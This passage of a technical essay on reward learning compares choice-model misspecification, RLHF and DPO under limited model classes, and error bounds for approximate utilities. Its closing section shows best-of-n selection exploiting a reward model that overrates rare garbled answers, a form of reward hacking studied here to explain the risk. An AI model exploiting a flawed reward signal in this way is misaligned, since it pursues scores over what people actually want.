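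The problem can remain even if the designers plan with her own discount factor, 0.95. At a discount factor of 0.96, the 62% is equally consistent with an advance that costs 95.5 now and pays 100 next month. A learner that inferred this reward function would reject the advance when planning at 0.95, although she would rather take it.

Errors about the consequences of actions can do the same. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a grid where the ground may be slippery, so that trying to go right moves it straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. If one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, both average 1 on slippery ground. A learner that watches someone there can't tell which of the two functions that person has. On firm ground, where the agent always goes where it means to, the first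 function rewards going right and the second penalises it.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no choice model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward is robust to small errors in the predicted behaviour itself. A person who values tea 0.01 above coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses tea 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in the choice model can reverse the learned preference. They concede that this isn't very worrying on its own, since few people have such weak preferences about everything. But excluding small rewards doesn't restore robustness, because large rewards can nearly cancel out, as they do in the advance.

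### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, though they too begin with a worst case. When actions vary continuously, then for any data set there is a possible person who deviates arbitrarily little from the assumed choice model, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This person deviates from the model only for actions very close to the recorded ones. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because real people's quirks don't depend on which actions end up in the data.

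Their main theorem gives a condition under which the error stays in proportion:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL(true behaviour, assumed behaviour)

The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that its graph bends downwards everywhere by at least an amount that c specifies. Hong and colleagues explain the idea with someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. They find in experiments that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it. They expect that a weaker condition would be enough.

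For a person with the wrong discount factor, the KL divergence is at most a constant times the error in the discount factor. The constant can be large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, the bound is 20, so the model could give the person's actual behaviour a probability of about two in a billion. The bound therefore shows that the error shrinks as the choice model improves, but puts only a loose limit on its size.

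The experiments tell us more about how large the errors in the inferred reward are. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated the randomness of their surroundings, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-optimal play inferred the wrong location for the pad. The error fell as Hong and colleagues gradually moved the assumed choice model towards the players' real behaviour, and small errors in the model never caused very large errors in the reward.

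These findings are compatible with the negative results because the two groups measure different things. Suppose the learner in the example of the advance already knows that the advance costs 100 next month and only has to infer its value now. The learner infers 96.5 instead of 95.5. By Hong and colleagues' measure, this is an error of about 1%, in proportion to the error in the discount factor. By STARC, it is the largest error possible, because it reverses the recommendation at a discount factor of 0.96. The woman loses only 0.5, which is small compared with 100 but is all that was at stake in the decision. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters can be tiny for reward functions with opposite rankings and huge for functions with the same ranking.

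They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, when in most real problems several fit equally well. In each experiment, the learner had to find only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left little room for large rewards that cancel out. Keeping the hypothesis class small can protect a learner from such rewards, but it also makes the class more likely to exclude the true utility function.

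### Options the person did not have

A choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper and larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

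If a person does something that the robot's assumptions rule out, the robot can detect that those assumptions are wrong and fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied mistakes that the robot can't detect this way. They simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava, gave the robot an incorrect list of the routes available to those people, and compared its later performance with that of a robot that had the correct list. The difference is the robot's regret, which is negative when the mistake helped.

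| Robot's list of options | Could the person choose the best option on either list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.06 |

Mistakes in the robot's list of the person's options were harmless on average when the best option was open to her. She picks that option whether the robot's list or her own is the correct one, so swapping the two lists turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if both mistakes are equally likely. Individual mistakes still mattered, and the standard deviation of regret was about half a unit when the robot's list was too short or too long. A list that was too short tended to make the robot overconfident, and one that was too long tended to make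 it underconfident.

The average regret of 2.06 comes mostly from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake. The very high regrets occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, both routes open to the person are long and cross a lot of lava, and she picks the slightly better one. The robot's list leaves out the other bad route and includes several short ones with less lava, so the robot concludes that she likes long routes and lava.

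Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes the most harmful type of mistake rarer. The advice doesn't help the shopper, whose robot already counts every packet on the shelf as an option. The averages also don't measure how often each type of mistake occurs in reality, because the lists were random. In a test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot inferred that she had rejected a route that avoided the lava entirely, and its regret was 0.67.

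### Judging by regret

RLHF for robots and games usually assumes that people compare clips by adding up the reward in each. Knox and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead compare clips by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done.

Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards add up to −2 in both clips, so the usual model predicts that people are indifferent. But each step away wastes two units, one for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. This waste is the regret, which is 0 in the first clip and 4 in the second. A Bradley-Terry model based on regret predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

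In Knox and colleagues' tests with human preferences, the regret model described people's choices better than the usual model, and the reward functions learned with it performed better. They left its use with deep learning to future work. The regret model is harder to apply because calculating regret for a candidate reward function requires working out the best possible behaviour under it. It also assumes the people who judge the clips know what that behaviour is.

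*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. In the robot example, the learner finds a "reward" of 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. This is the optimal advantage, the negative of the regret for a single step. Maximising it still takes the robot to the goal by the shortest route, since only optimal steps avoid a penalty. But it can give the wrong route if the surroundings change. If someone opens a door behind the robot that leads to a shortcut, the shortcut is the better route under the true reward of −1 per step, but the learned reward still penalises every step towards the door.

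The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, and the actions have no random effects. A pair of complete chatbot answers to the same prompt meets these conditions. The distinction therefore matters mainly for short clips like those in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

### The wrong curve

People may also compare the right quantities but make errors in a different pattern from the one the learner assumes. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic link function, the curve that turns a difference in scores into a choice probability. Li and Duan proved in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989) that a learner with the wrong link function can still recover the weights of a linear utility function up to a common scale factor, if the features are distributed symmetrically enough.

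For comparisons, let d be the difference in features between two options and w* the true weights, so that the probability of choosing the first option depends only on w*·d. The symmetry condition is that for any other weights w, the average of w·d among pairs with the same w*·d is a fixed multiple of w*·d. This holds if the differences are normally distributed, or more generally if their density has elliptical contours around zero. Because the logistic loss is convex, replacing each pair's score w·d with that average can't make the fit worse. Some multiple of w* therefore fits at least as well as w, so the best fit points in the direction of w*.

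Suppose the delivery company now records both safety and speed, and its manager, whose utility is 2 × safety + 1 × speed, picks the better trip 90% of the time, however large or small the difference. Her choices are far from the logistic curve, but if the differences between trips are normally distributed, the learner still finds that safety matters twice as much as speed.

But suppose that the trips in each pair differ in only one feature, by one unit. The manager picks the safer trip in 90% of the pairs that differ in safety and the faster trip in 90% of the pairs that differ in speed, so the learner gives both features a weight of 2.2. It will then choose a trip that is 1.5 units faster and 1 unit less safe, which lowers her utility by 0.5. Because each comparison varies only one feature, the data don't show how she trades safety against speed.

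Li and Duan's result covers linear utilities with fixed features, whereas a neural reward model usually learns its features from the same comparisons. The result also leaves the utility's scale undetermined, which matters because RLHF weighs reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

### Learning the choice model too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that learning the choice model from behaviour along with the utility function, to avoid assuming a wrong one, cannot succeed without further assumptions.

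They call the choice model a planner, which is anything that turns a reward function into a policy. Suppose the learner already knows what a person would do in every situation, so that more data can't help. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into exactly this behaviour, because a planner is free to ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Alice's record is consistent with all of these explanations:

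- She wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- She wants to relax for exactly eight days and then work, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants the reverse of everything she does, and she always takes the worst action available.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The three explanations above contain little else, so they are among the simplest in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the correct explanation also produces one that predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, but has the opposite values.

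They also argue, without proving it, that the correct explanation is considerably longer than the simplest ones. It would have to specify people's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but the designer would already have to know that explanation.

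Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people regularly work out what others want and often agree about it. They conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough for a learner.

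The procrastination case gives some support to this hope. Steinhardt and Evans's second learner could infer Alice's reward, noise and discounting all at once because it assumed that she was either close to optimal or a hyperbolic discounter, which rules out all three odd explanations. That assumption could be wrong for someone else, and weaker ones may not be enough. Assuming only that people get what they want more often than chance would rule out the explanation that Alice always takes the worst action, but not the explanation that she wanted to relax for eight days. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on several similar tasks, and found it difficult without prior knowledge.

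One could also ask Alice whether she cares about the paper. But her answer is more behaviour, and a learner can use it as evidence only with an assumption about when people are sincere and know their own minds. This assumption seems reasonable for Alice, but people's judgements of their own rationality are not always stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other answer.

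## Reward models and policies too limited for the task

Training a language model on human comparisons can go wrong if its reward model or policy network is too limited. This can happen even if everyone shares one utility function and chooses exactly by the Bradley-Terry rule, and developers can collect as many comparisons as they like.

Because DPO's implicit reward is β × log(policy probability / starting probability), any limit on the policies it can learn also limits the rewards it can represent. For example, if training always changes the probabilities of two answers by the same factor, their implicit rewards are always equal, and DPO can't learn that people prefer one to the other.

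### Four cases

Shi and colleagues work out which method does better when the data are unlimited and each stage of training finds its exact optimum. They measure a policy's value as its average true reward minus β × KL(policy, starting policy), the quantity RLHF would maximise if it used the true reward function.

| | Reward class adequate | Reward class too small |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class adequate | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
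| Policy class too small | RLHF is at least as good | No general order, but a tie if the reward class matches DPO's implicit rewards |

When the reward model class and the policy class are both adequate, the reward model learns the true reward function and RLHF then finds the best policy. DPO finds the same policy, because that policy's implicit reward predicts people's choices perfectly.

If only the policy class is too small, RLHF still learns the true reward function and picks the best policy its network can represent. DPO chooses from the same policies by a different criterion, so it can't do better and may do worse. If only the reward class is too small, DPO finds the best policy, while RLHF optimises a faulty reward.

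### An example with three answers

One of Shi and colleagues' examples shows how the criteria differ. To make it concrete, suppose a chatbot can answer a complaint formally, casually, or in an awkward mixture of the two styles. The formal and casual answers each have a true reward of 1, and the mixture has a reward of 0. The chatbot starts by giving each answer a third of the time. Training can change only one number, s, which makes the chatbot more formal or more casual. The probabilities of the formal answer, the casual answer and the mixture are proportional to

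e^s, e^(−s), 1

Apart from a constant, the implicit rewards are therefore βs, −βs and 0. The mixture's implicit reward is always halfway between the other two, although its true reward is lower than either of theirs.

People choose the formal answer over the mixture 73% of the time, and the casual answer over the mixture just as often. They choose the formal answer over the casual one half the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit is s = 0 for any β. Raising s slightly above zero improves the prediction for formal versus mixture, but it worsens the prediction for casual versus mixture by as much. It also makes the correct prediction for formal versus casual wrong. Lowering s has the same effect with the styles reversed. DPO therefore leaves the chatbot unchanged, and it still gives the awkward mixture a third of the time.

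RLHF first learns the true rewards, then evaluates how the chatbot would behave at each value of s. At s = 2, the chatbot gives the awkward answer only 12% of the time. With β = 0.1, the best s is about 10, where nearly all answers are formal (s = −10 would be just as good). The policy's value is then 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO. An unrestricted policy could reach 0.96 by dividing its answers between the two good styles.

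RLHF scores each policy by the rewards of the answers it gives, whereas DPO scores it by how well the rewards implied by its probabilities predict people's comparisons. If the policy class is adequate, the same policy is best by both criteria. But in this example, the policies that avoid the awkward answer imply that people strongly prefer formal answers to casual ones, or the reverse, when they have no such preference.

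Fresh data may not help. In online DPO, people compare new answers drawn from the current policy during training. Shi and colleagues test a version of the example in which each good answer has a reward of 12, β is 1 and s must stay between −2 and 2. They prove that online DPO returns the starting policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its training resemble RLHF. That policy has a value of 8, while RLHF reaches 9.9.

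The result reverses if the policy is unrestricted and the reward model can score answers only by their formality. The reward model then gives all three answers the same score, for the same reason that DPO produced s = 0. Changing the policy cannot raise this score, so RLHF's value stays at 0.67, while DPO's reaches 0.96.

### When both classes are too small

If the reward model can represent the reward functions that DPO's policies encode, and no others, RLHF and DPO fit the same class of functions to the same comparisons and learn the same reward. The policy that encodes this reward is also the best policy for it, so both methods produce the same policy.

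Online DPO can then beat both ordinary DPO and RLHF by changing the mix of comparisons. Suppose the formal answer has a reward of 24, the casual one 12 and the mixture 0, with β = 1 and s again between −2 and 2. Ordinary DPO and RLHF both stop at s = 0.76, which raises the policy's value from 12 to 15.6. They go no further because people nearly always choose the casual answer over the mixture, and this class can fit that choice only by lowering s. As online DPO makes the chatbot more formal, comparisons between the casual answer and the mixture fall from a third of the total to under 2%. Online DPO therefore continues to s = 2, where the policy's value is 20.3. Collecting data from the current policy doesn't always help, though, since it also kept the sugar app switching between its two bad recommendations.

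When the classes don't match, either RLHF or DPO can do better, and a reward that fits the data worse can produce a better policy. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the reward model might have only one function available, which scores the formal answer at 0.1, the casual one at −0.1 and the mixture at 0. This function predicts people's choices less well than equal scores do. But RLHF then reaches s = 1, where the policy's value is 0.73, while the value under DPO stays at 0.67. RLHF does better because the false preference for formality happens to move the chatbot away from the awkward answer.

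Shi and colleagues also give an example in which a larger reward class makes RLHF perform worse than DPO. The difference in value is less than 0.00001, so the example shows only that this can happen.

They say that the outcome in all these cases depends on the quality of the reward, whether explicit or implicit. They calculate that, to produce the best policy, a reward model should minimise the squared error in reward differences between answers that the resulting policy would give. This assumes that the policy network can represent the best policy for each candidate reward. Maximum likelihood instead minimises errors in the predicted choices between answers in the data, which may be quite different answers, so quality here can't mean accuracy on the recorded comparisons.

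### Tests with a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, an older language model with 774 million parameters, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward function. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layer and a final scoring unit.

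RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being more limited than the policy. When both were strong, the two methods did not fully tie as predicted. RLHF gained a clear advantage as the researchers raised the reward multiplier from 0.4 to 1 to 4. They had predicted this advantage from a separate calculation, in which online DPO's training objective differs from RLHF's when rewards are large.

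The effects went in the direction the theory predicts, but the setup favoured it. When the reward class was meant to be adequate, RLHF received the true reward function instead of learning it from comparisons. Freezing layers reduces what a network can represent, but it may also make the network harder to train.

### Simple rewards and limited data

DPO can be at a disadvantage with limited data even if both classes are adequate. Suppose an answer consists of two words, each of which has d measurable features, and only k of the first word's features affect the reward. A reward model has to find k weights that aren't zero. DPO has to learn how likely the policy should be to start with each word, and the right probability depends on what is likely to come next:

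target for the first word = its own reward + β × log(average of exp(reward of the second word / β))

The average is over the second words that the starting policy would produce. Shi and colleagues construct a case where this term depends on all d features of the first word, even though the reward depends on only k of them. With n comparisons, the squared error in reward differences is at most of order k log d / n for a suitable reward model and at least of order d / n for DPO. If 10 out of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

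Getting this advantage requires searching for the best set of k features, which is usually too slow when d is large. Shi and colleagues also analyse a faster method that penalises the size of the weights, but they can guarantee only an error of order √(k log d / n). Their lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least of order d². With 1,000 features and a million comparisons, the fast method's guarantee is about 0.008 and DPO's is about 0.001. Plain maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a reward model, has a guarantee of order d / n, like DPO's. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a practical way of fitting rewards beats DPO.

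The advantage also shrinks as more features matter. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues, who found that an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its available features. With 4,096 features, k log d would then be 35–62% of d, so the advantage would be less than threefold.

In their own experiment, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which answer was better or safer. A separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. This supports their conclusion that reward models need less data but doesn't show that sparse rewards are the reason.

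### DPO as a projection

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can do worse than leave a policy unchanged. Like other maximum likelihood fits, DPO minimises a sum of KL divergences weighted by how often the data compare each pair. If the data contain n comparisons of a pair, people choose the first response with probability p, and DPO's policy implies a probability of q, that pair contributes

n × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

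The weights on the logarithms are the true probabilities. (Gopalan and colleagues call this "reverse" KL, but many authors use that name for the opposite direction.)

A reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for every possible combination of prompt and response. A network with fewer parameters than dimensions can represent only the points on a lower-dimensional surface in this space. DPO projects the true reward function onto that surface, and the resulting point depends on how many times each pair of responses is compared.

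Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is the best. The policy is the same restricted one as the chatbot's, but the rewards are different. It gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1, starting from t = 0. Training can make the second response more likely only by lowering t, which makes the first less likely.

Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. People choose the first 73% of the time. The implicit rewards of these responses differ by βt, so DPO sets βt close to 1 and raises t. With β = 2, t ends up at 0.5. The expected reward is then

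(e^0.5 + 2e^(−0.5)) / (e^0.5 + e^(−0.5) + 1) = 0.88

This is lower than the starting policy's expected reward of 1, even though the data are unlimited and people follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly. The next table shows how the result depends on the mix of comparisons.

| Policy (β = 2) | t | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
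| DPO, nearly all comparisons of responses 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 19% | 0.88 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | −0.21 | 41% | 1.08 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons of responses 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 42% | 1.09 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 45% | 1.13 |

If RLHF has learned the true reward function, it can't lower the expected reward. The starting policy has no KL penalty, so any policy that replaces it must have an expected reward at least as high.

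Earlier work had argued that DPO needs good coverage, meaning that the starting policy gives every response a reasonable probability. Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO fails here even though coverage is perfect, with every response starting at a probability of one third. However, the failure requires a lopsided mix of comparisons. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO reduces the expected reward only when comparisons of responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data. Pairs drawn at random from the starting policy would be evenly mixed, and DPO would help. The risk is greater when the responses come from another source, such as a mixture of other models.

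### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' repair uses the fact that different reward functions can lead RLHF to the same policy. When β is large, the policy stays near its starting point, and the best small change in t depends only on the difference between the rewards of responses 1 and 2. That difference is 1 both for the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and for rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the two sets lead to almost the same policy, and DPO can represent the second set.

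Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response, and allows only offsets that wouldn't change RLHF's policy. In the example, the offsets for responses 1 and 2 must be equal. The true rewards then split exactly:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The policy encodes the first part, which requires t = −0.25 when β = 2, and the offsets account for the rest. The combined model can fit every comparison perfectly, so the mix no longer matters as long as the data connect all three responses. The expected reward is 1.09, slightly below RLHF's, because this calculation is only accurate for small changes to the policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as β grows.

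AuxDPO was tested with the 8-billion-parameter open language model Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The model was trained on general comparisons of chatbot answers in one setting and on part of MMLU-Pro itself in the other. IPO and DPOP are two earlier modifications of DPO.

| Method | Accuracy after training on other data | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
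|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

DPO training on other data made the model worse in some subjects. For example, it lowered accuracy on history questions from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%.

These are large gains, but they don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's poor results. Nobody knows the true reward function behind these comparisons, so Gopalan and colleagues couldn't check whether DPO's policies could represent it. They also didn't compare AuxDPO with two-stage RLHF, which it is supposed to approximate. IPO and DPOP recovered part of the gain without the offsets, which suggests that ordinary DPO had other weaknesses in this test. AuxDPO led DPO by 12 percentage points when the training data came from elsewhere, compared with 5 when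 it didn't. The network was the same in both settings, so part of the lead may come from better generalisation to unfamiliar questions.

The version of AuxDPO that Gopalan and colleagues used for large networks also differs from the one in the theorem. It gives each recorded comparison two offsets, one for each answer. The network has far more weights than there are recorded answers. If each answer would change those weights in an independent direction, only offsets of zero meet the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. Gopalan and colleagues instead impose the restriction approximately, on one small batch of data at a time, and prevent the offsets from all becoming zero. The offsets might then help in some other way, perhaps by compensating for mistakes in the labels.

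### When the starting policy favours the worse answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate a different problem, which can arise even if the policy network can represent anything. They claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives every preferred answer a higher probability than the answer it beat. The RLHF-optimal policy satisfies

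final log-odds of the better answer = starting log-odds + (difference in reward) / β

Suppose the starting policy gives the worse of two answers ten times as often as the better one, so the better answer's log-odds are −2.30. If the better answer's reward is higher by 1 and β is 1, RLHF raises the log-odds to −1.30. The policy still gives the worse answer 3.7 times as often, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the starting policy.

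Yang and colleagues are right that DPO improves the better answer relative to the starting policy without guaranteeing that it comes out ahead, but the same is true of RLHF. People choose the better answer 73% of the time, so the policy that minimises DPO's expected loss also raises the log-odds by exactly 1, to −1.30. Shi and colleagues' proof that the two methods perform equally well when the reward and policy classes are both adequate doesn't require the starting policy to favour the better answer. Yang and colleagues' condition identifies when the optimal policy for the RLHF objective ranks two answers in the wrong order. They say that RLHF's result is then the best trade-off between reward and the penalty.

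They also argue that DPO can get stuck in practice, because each comparison influences training less as the policy moves away from its starting point. In the example, that influence falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.09 when the two answers become equally likely. Training would therefore slow down a lot before reversing the original preference, though the RLHF-optimal policy doesn't reverse it either.

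Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for giving preferred answers higher probability. The resulting loss requires the policy to raise the better answer's log-odds by an extra margin. In the example, a margin above 1.30 would be enough. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus puts the preferred answer ahead in every recorded pair. This guarantee assumes the recorded winner is the better answer. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, people in this example choose the worse answer 27% of the time, and when they do, CPO may push the policy further in the wrong direction.

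In their tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 19.2% before training to 28.9% with DPO and 32.6% with CPO. The 90% confidence intervals for the two methods almost overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, CPO led DPO by 1.5 percentage points after a correction for answer length. As with AuxDPO, the comparison doesn't include two-stage RLHF. A higher win rate also doesn't show how often the starting policy had prevented DPO from favouring the better answer.

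### The argument from network size

One objection is that modern networks have billions of parameters, so the rewards and policies they can't represent may not matter. Yang and colleagues rely on a version of this argument. Their theory allows for a gap between the target and the best available policy, and they expect the gap to be small in very large networks, but don't test this.

The objection has some merit. The examples with three responses have only one adjustable parameter, whereas a large network has far more parameters than a typical data set has answers. If each answer would change the parameters in a direction independent of the others, small adjustments could give the answers in the data set any pattern of implicit rewards. DPO would then be well specified on its training comparisons, and its mistakes would have to come from how it generalises to other answers.

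Gopalan and colleagues reply that the number of possible prompts and responses far exceeds the number of parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 possible 100-word answers. Some reward functions must therefore lie outside the class, but people's actual preferences may still lie in or near it. A straight line, for example, has only two parameters but can describe infinitely many points if they happen to lie on a line.

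Shi and colleagues argue more convincingly that DPO needs its policy to represent something harder than the reward. In sudoku, for example, a reward model only has to check whether a completed grid follows the rules. DPO's ideal policy must choose the first digit according to whether any good solution can follow from it, which may require solving the whole puzzle. A bigger network can handle harder puzzles, but there will always be some it can't solve whose solutions are easy to check. RLHF's policy has the same limits, but RLHF can search for the most successful policy within them. Whether a network is large enough therefore depends on the task, and one that is more than large enough for matters of tone may be too small for difficult mathematics.

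Developers also don't always adjust the whole network. Gopalan and colleagues trained from 25% to 100% of the layers, and in some tests only the last layer or a small add-on to it. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable parameters, but improved little beyond 75%. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was clear when very few parameters were trainable. That would be expected if misspecification were part of the problem, but AuxDPO often remained ahead even when the whole network was trainable.

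Comparisons between models of different sizes are less clear. Gopalan and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the better of two answers a higher probability after training on other data. On MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO improved on DPO by 10.9 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 6.3 for one with 1 billion and 6.1 for one with 8 billion. On RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons for testing reward models, the improvements were 26.5, 29.2 and 18.1 points. The advantage is smallest for the largest model on both benchmarks, but it is still more than 6 points. The smallest model also belongs to a different family from the other two, so size may not explain the differences.

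Shi and colleagues cite larger studies that fit their theory. Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF can beat DPO when it has a good reward model, and Xu and colleagues found the same with a perfect reward signal. DPO beat RLHF in Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, where RLHF used a reward model that Shi and colleagues consider weak. None of these studies isolates the effect of what the networks could represent, because RLHF also trains on new answers from its own policy and DPO ordinarily does not. A more direct test would train networks of increasing size on preference comparisons generated from a known reward function, to see whether the gap in value between DPO and RLHF disappears.

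Shi and colleagues note that avoiding misspecification in DPO may take a policy with more parameters than a reward model would need, which increases the number of comparisons required. In their linear model, DPO's error is of order d / n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons, so doubling the features means doubling the data to keep the same accuracy. Large neural networks often learn from less data than such formulas suggest, but a network large enough to represent the right policy can still have too few comparisons to learn it.

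## When an approximate utility function is good enough for decisions

A network trained on too few comparisons may still lead to good decisions. The learner doesn't need the true utility function, as long as the option it scores highest is nearly as good as the best one. How much error is acceptable depends on whether the errors are small for every option or only on average.

### Small errors on every option

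Suppose every learned score is within e of the option's true utility, once the same constant has been added to all the scores. A learner that picks the option with the highest score then loses at most 2e of true utility. To prove this, write u for true utility, s for the learned score, a for the best option and b for the one the learner picks:

u(b) ≥ s(b) − e ≥ s(a) − e ≥ u(a) − 2e

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because b has the highest learned score. The loss can be as large as 2e if the learner underrates the best option by e and overrates another by e. If the best option is better than every other option by more than 2e, the learner always chooses it. The same proof works for RLHF with a KL penalty, because the penalty for a given policy doesn't depend on the reward function.

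In the sugar example, the true utilities of zero, one and two spoonfuls are 0, 2 and 1. The closest straight line is 0.75 + 0.5 × spoonfuls, which gives scores of 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, each wrong by 0.75. No line can do better, because a line's middle score is the average of its end scores and the true middle utility is 1.5 above that average, so at least one error must be 0.75 or more. The bound on the loss is twice the largest error, or 1.5. The line recommends two spoonfuls instead of one, so the actual loss is 1.

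The same line correctly ranks both one and two spoonfuls above none. Its only wrong comparison is between one and two, so choosing by it gives the best option in any café that doesn't offer both. Whether a utility function is good enough therefore depends partly on the options available.

### Small errors on average

The bound of 2e holds only if the error is at most e for every option the learner might pick. Nobody can check this for a chatbot because it has too many possible answers. Developers can only measure the average error on a sample of answers, usually from the starting policy.

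Suppose the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of s on the starting policy's answers, and the new policy gives no answer more than C times as often as the starting policy did. Then

average error under the new policy ≤ √(average squared error under the new policy) ≤ √C × s

The first step holds because an average is never larger than the root-mean-square. The second holds because no answer's weight in the average grows by more than a factor of C.

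Best-of-n selection, a simple case, draws n answers from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. An answer must be among the n to be returned, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability under the starting policy, so C = n. With s = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.4 at n = 16 and 3.2 at n = 1,000. If true rewards run from 0 to 1, the second bound is too loose to be useful.

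A reward model can do well on standard measures of accuracy and still badly overrate a rare kind of bad answer. Suppose half a chatbot's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and nearly all the rest are poor, with a true reward of 0. One answer in 1,000 is garbled and also has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it at 3.16. If the model scores every other answer correctly, its root-mean-square error is 0.1, its correlation with the true reward is 0.98, and it ranks the worse answer higher in only one random pair in 1,000.

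| n | Chance of returning a garbled answer | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.37 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 3.16 | 0.00 |

The true reward peaks at n = 9 and then declines, while the learned reward keeps rising. By n = 1,000 the chatbot does worse than if it had returned its first answer.

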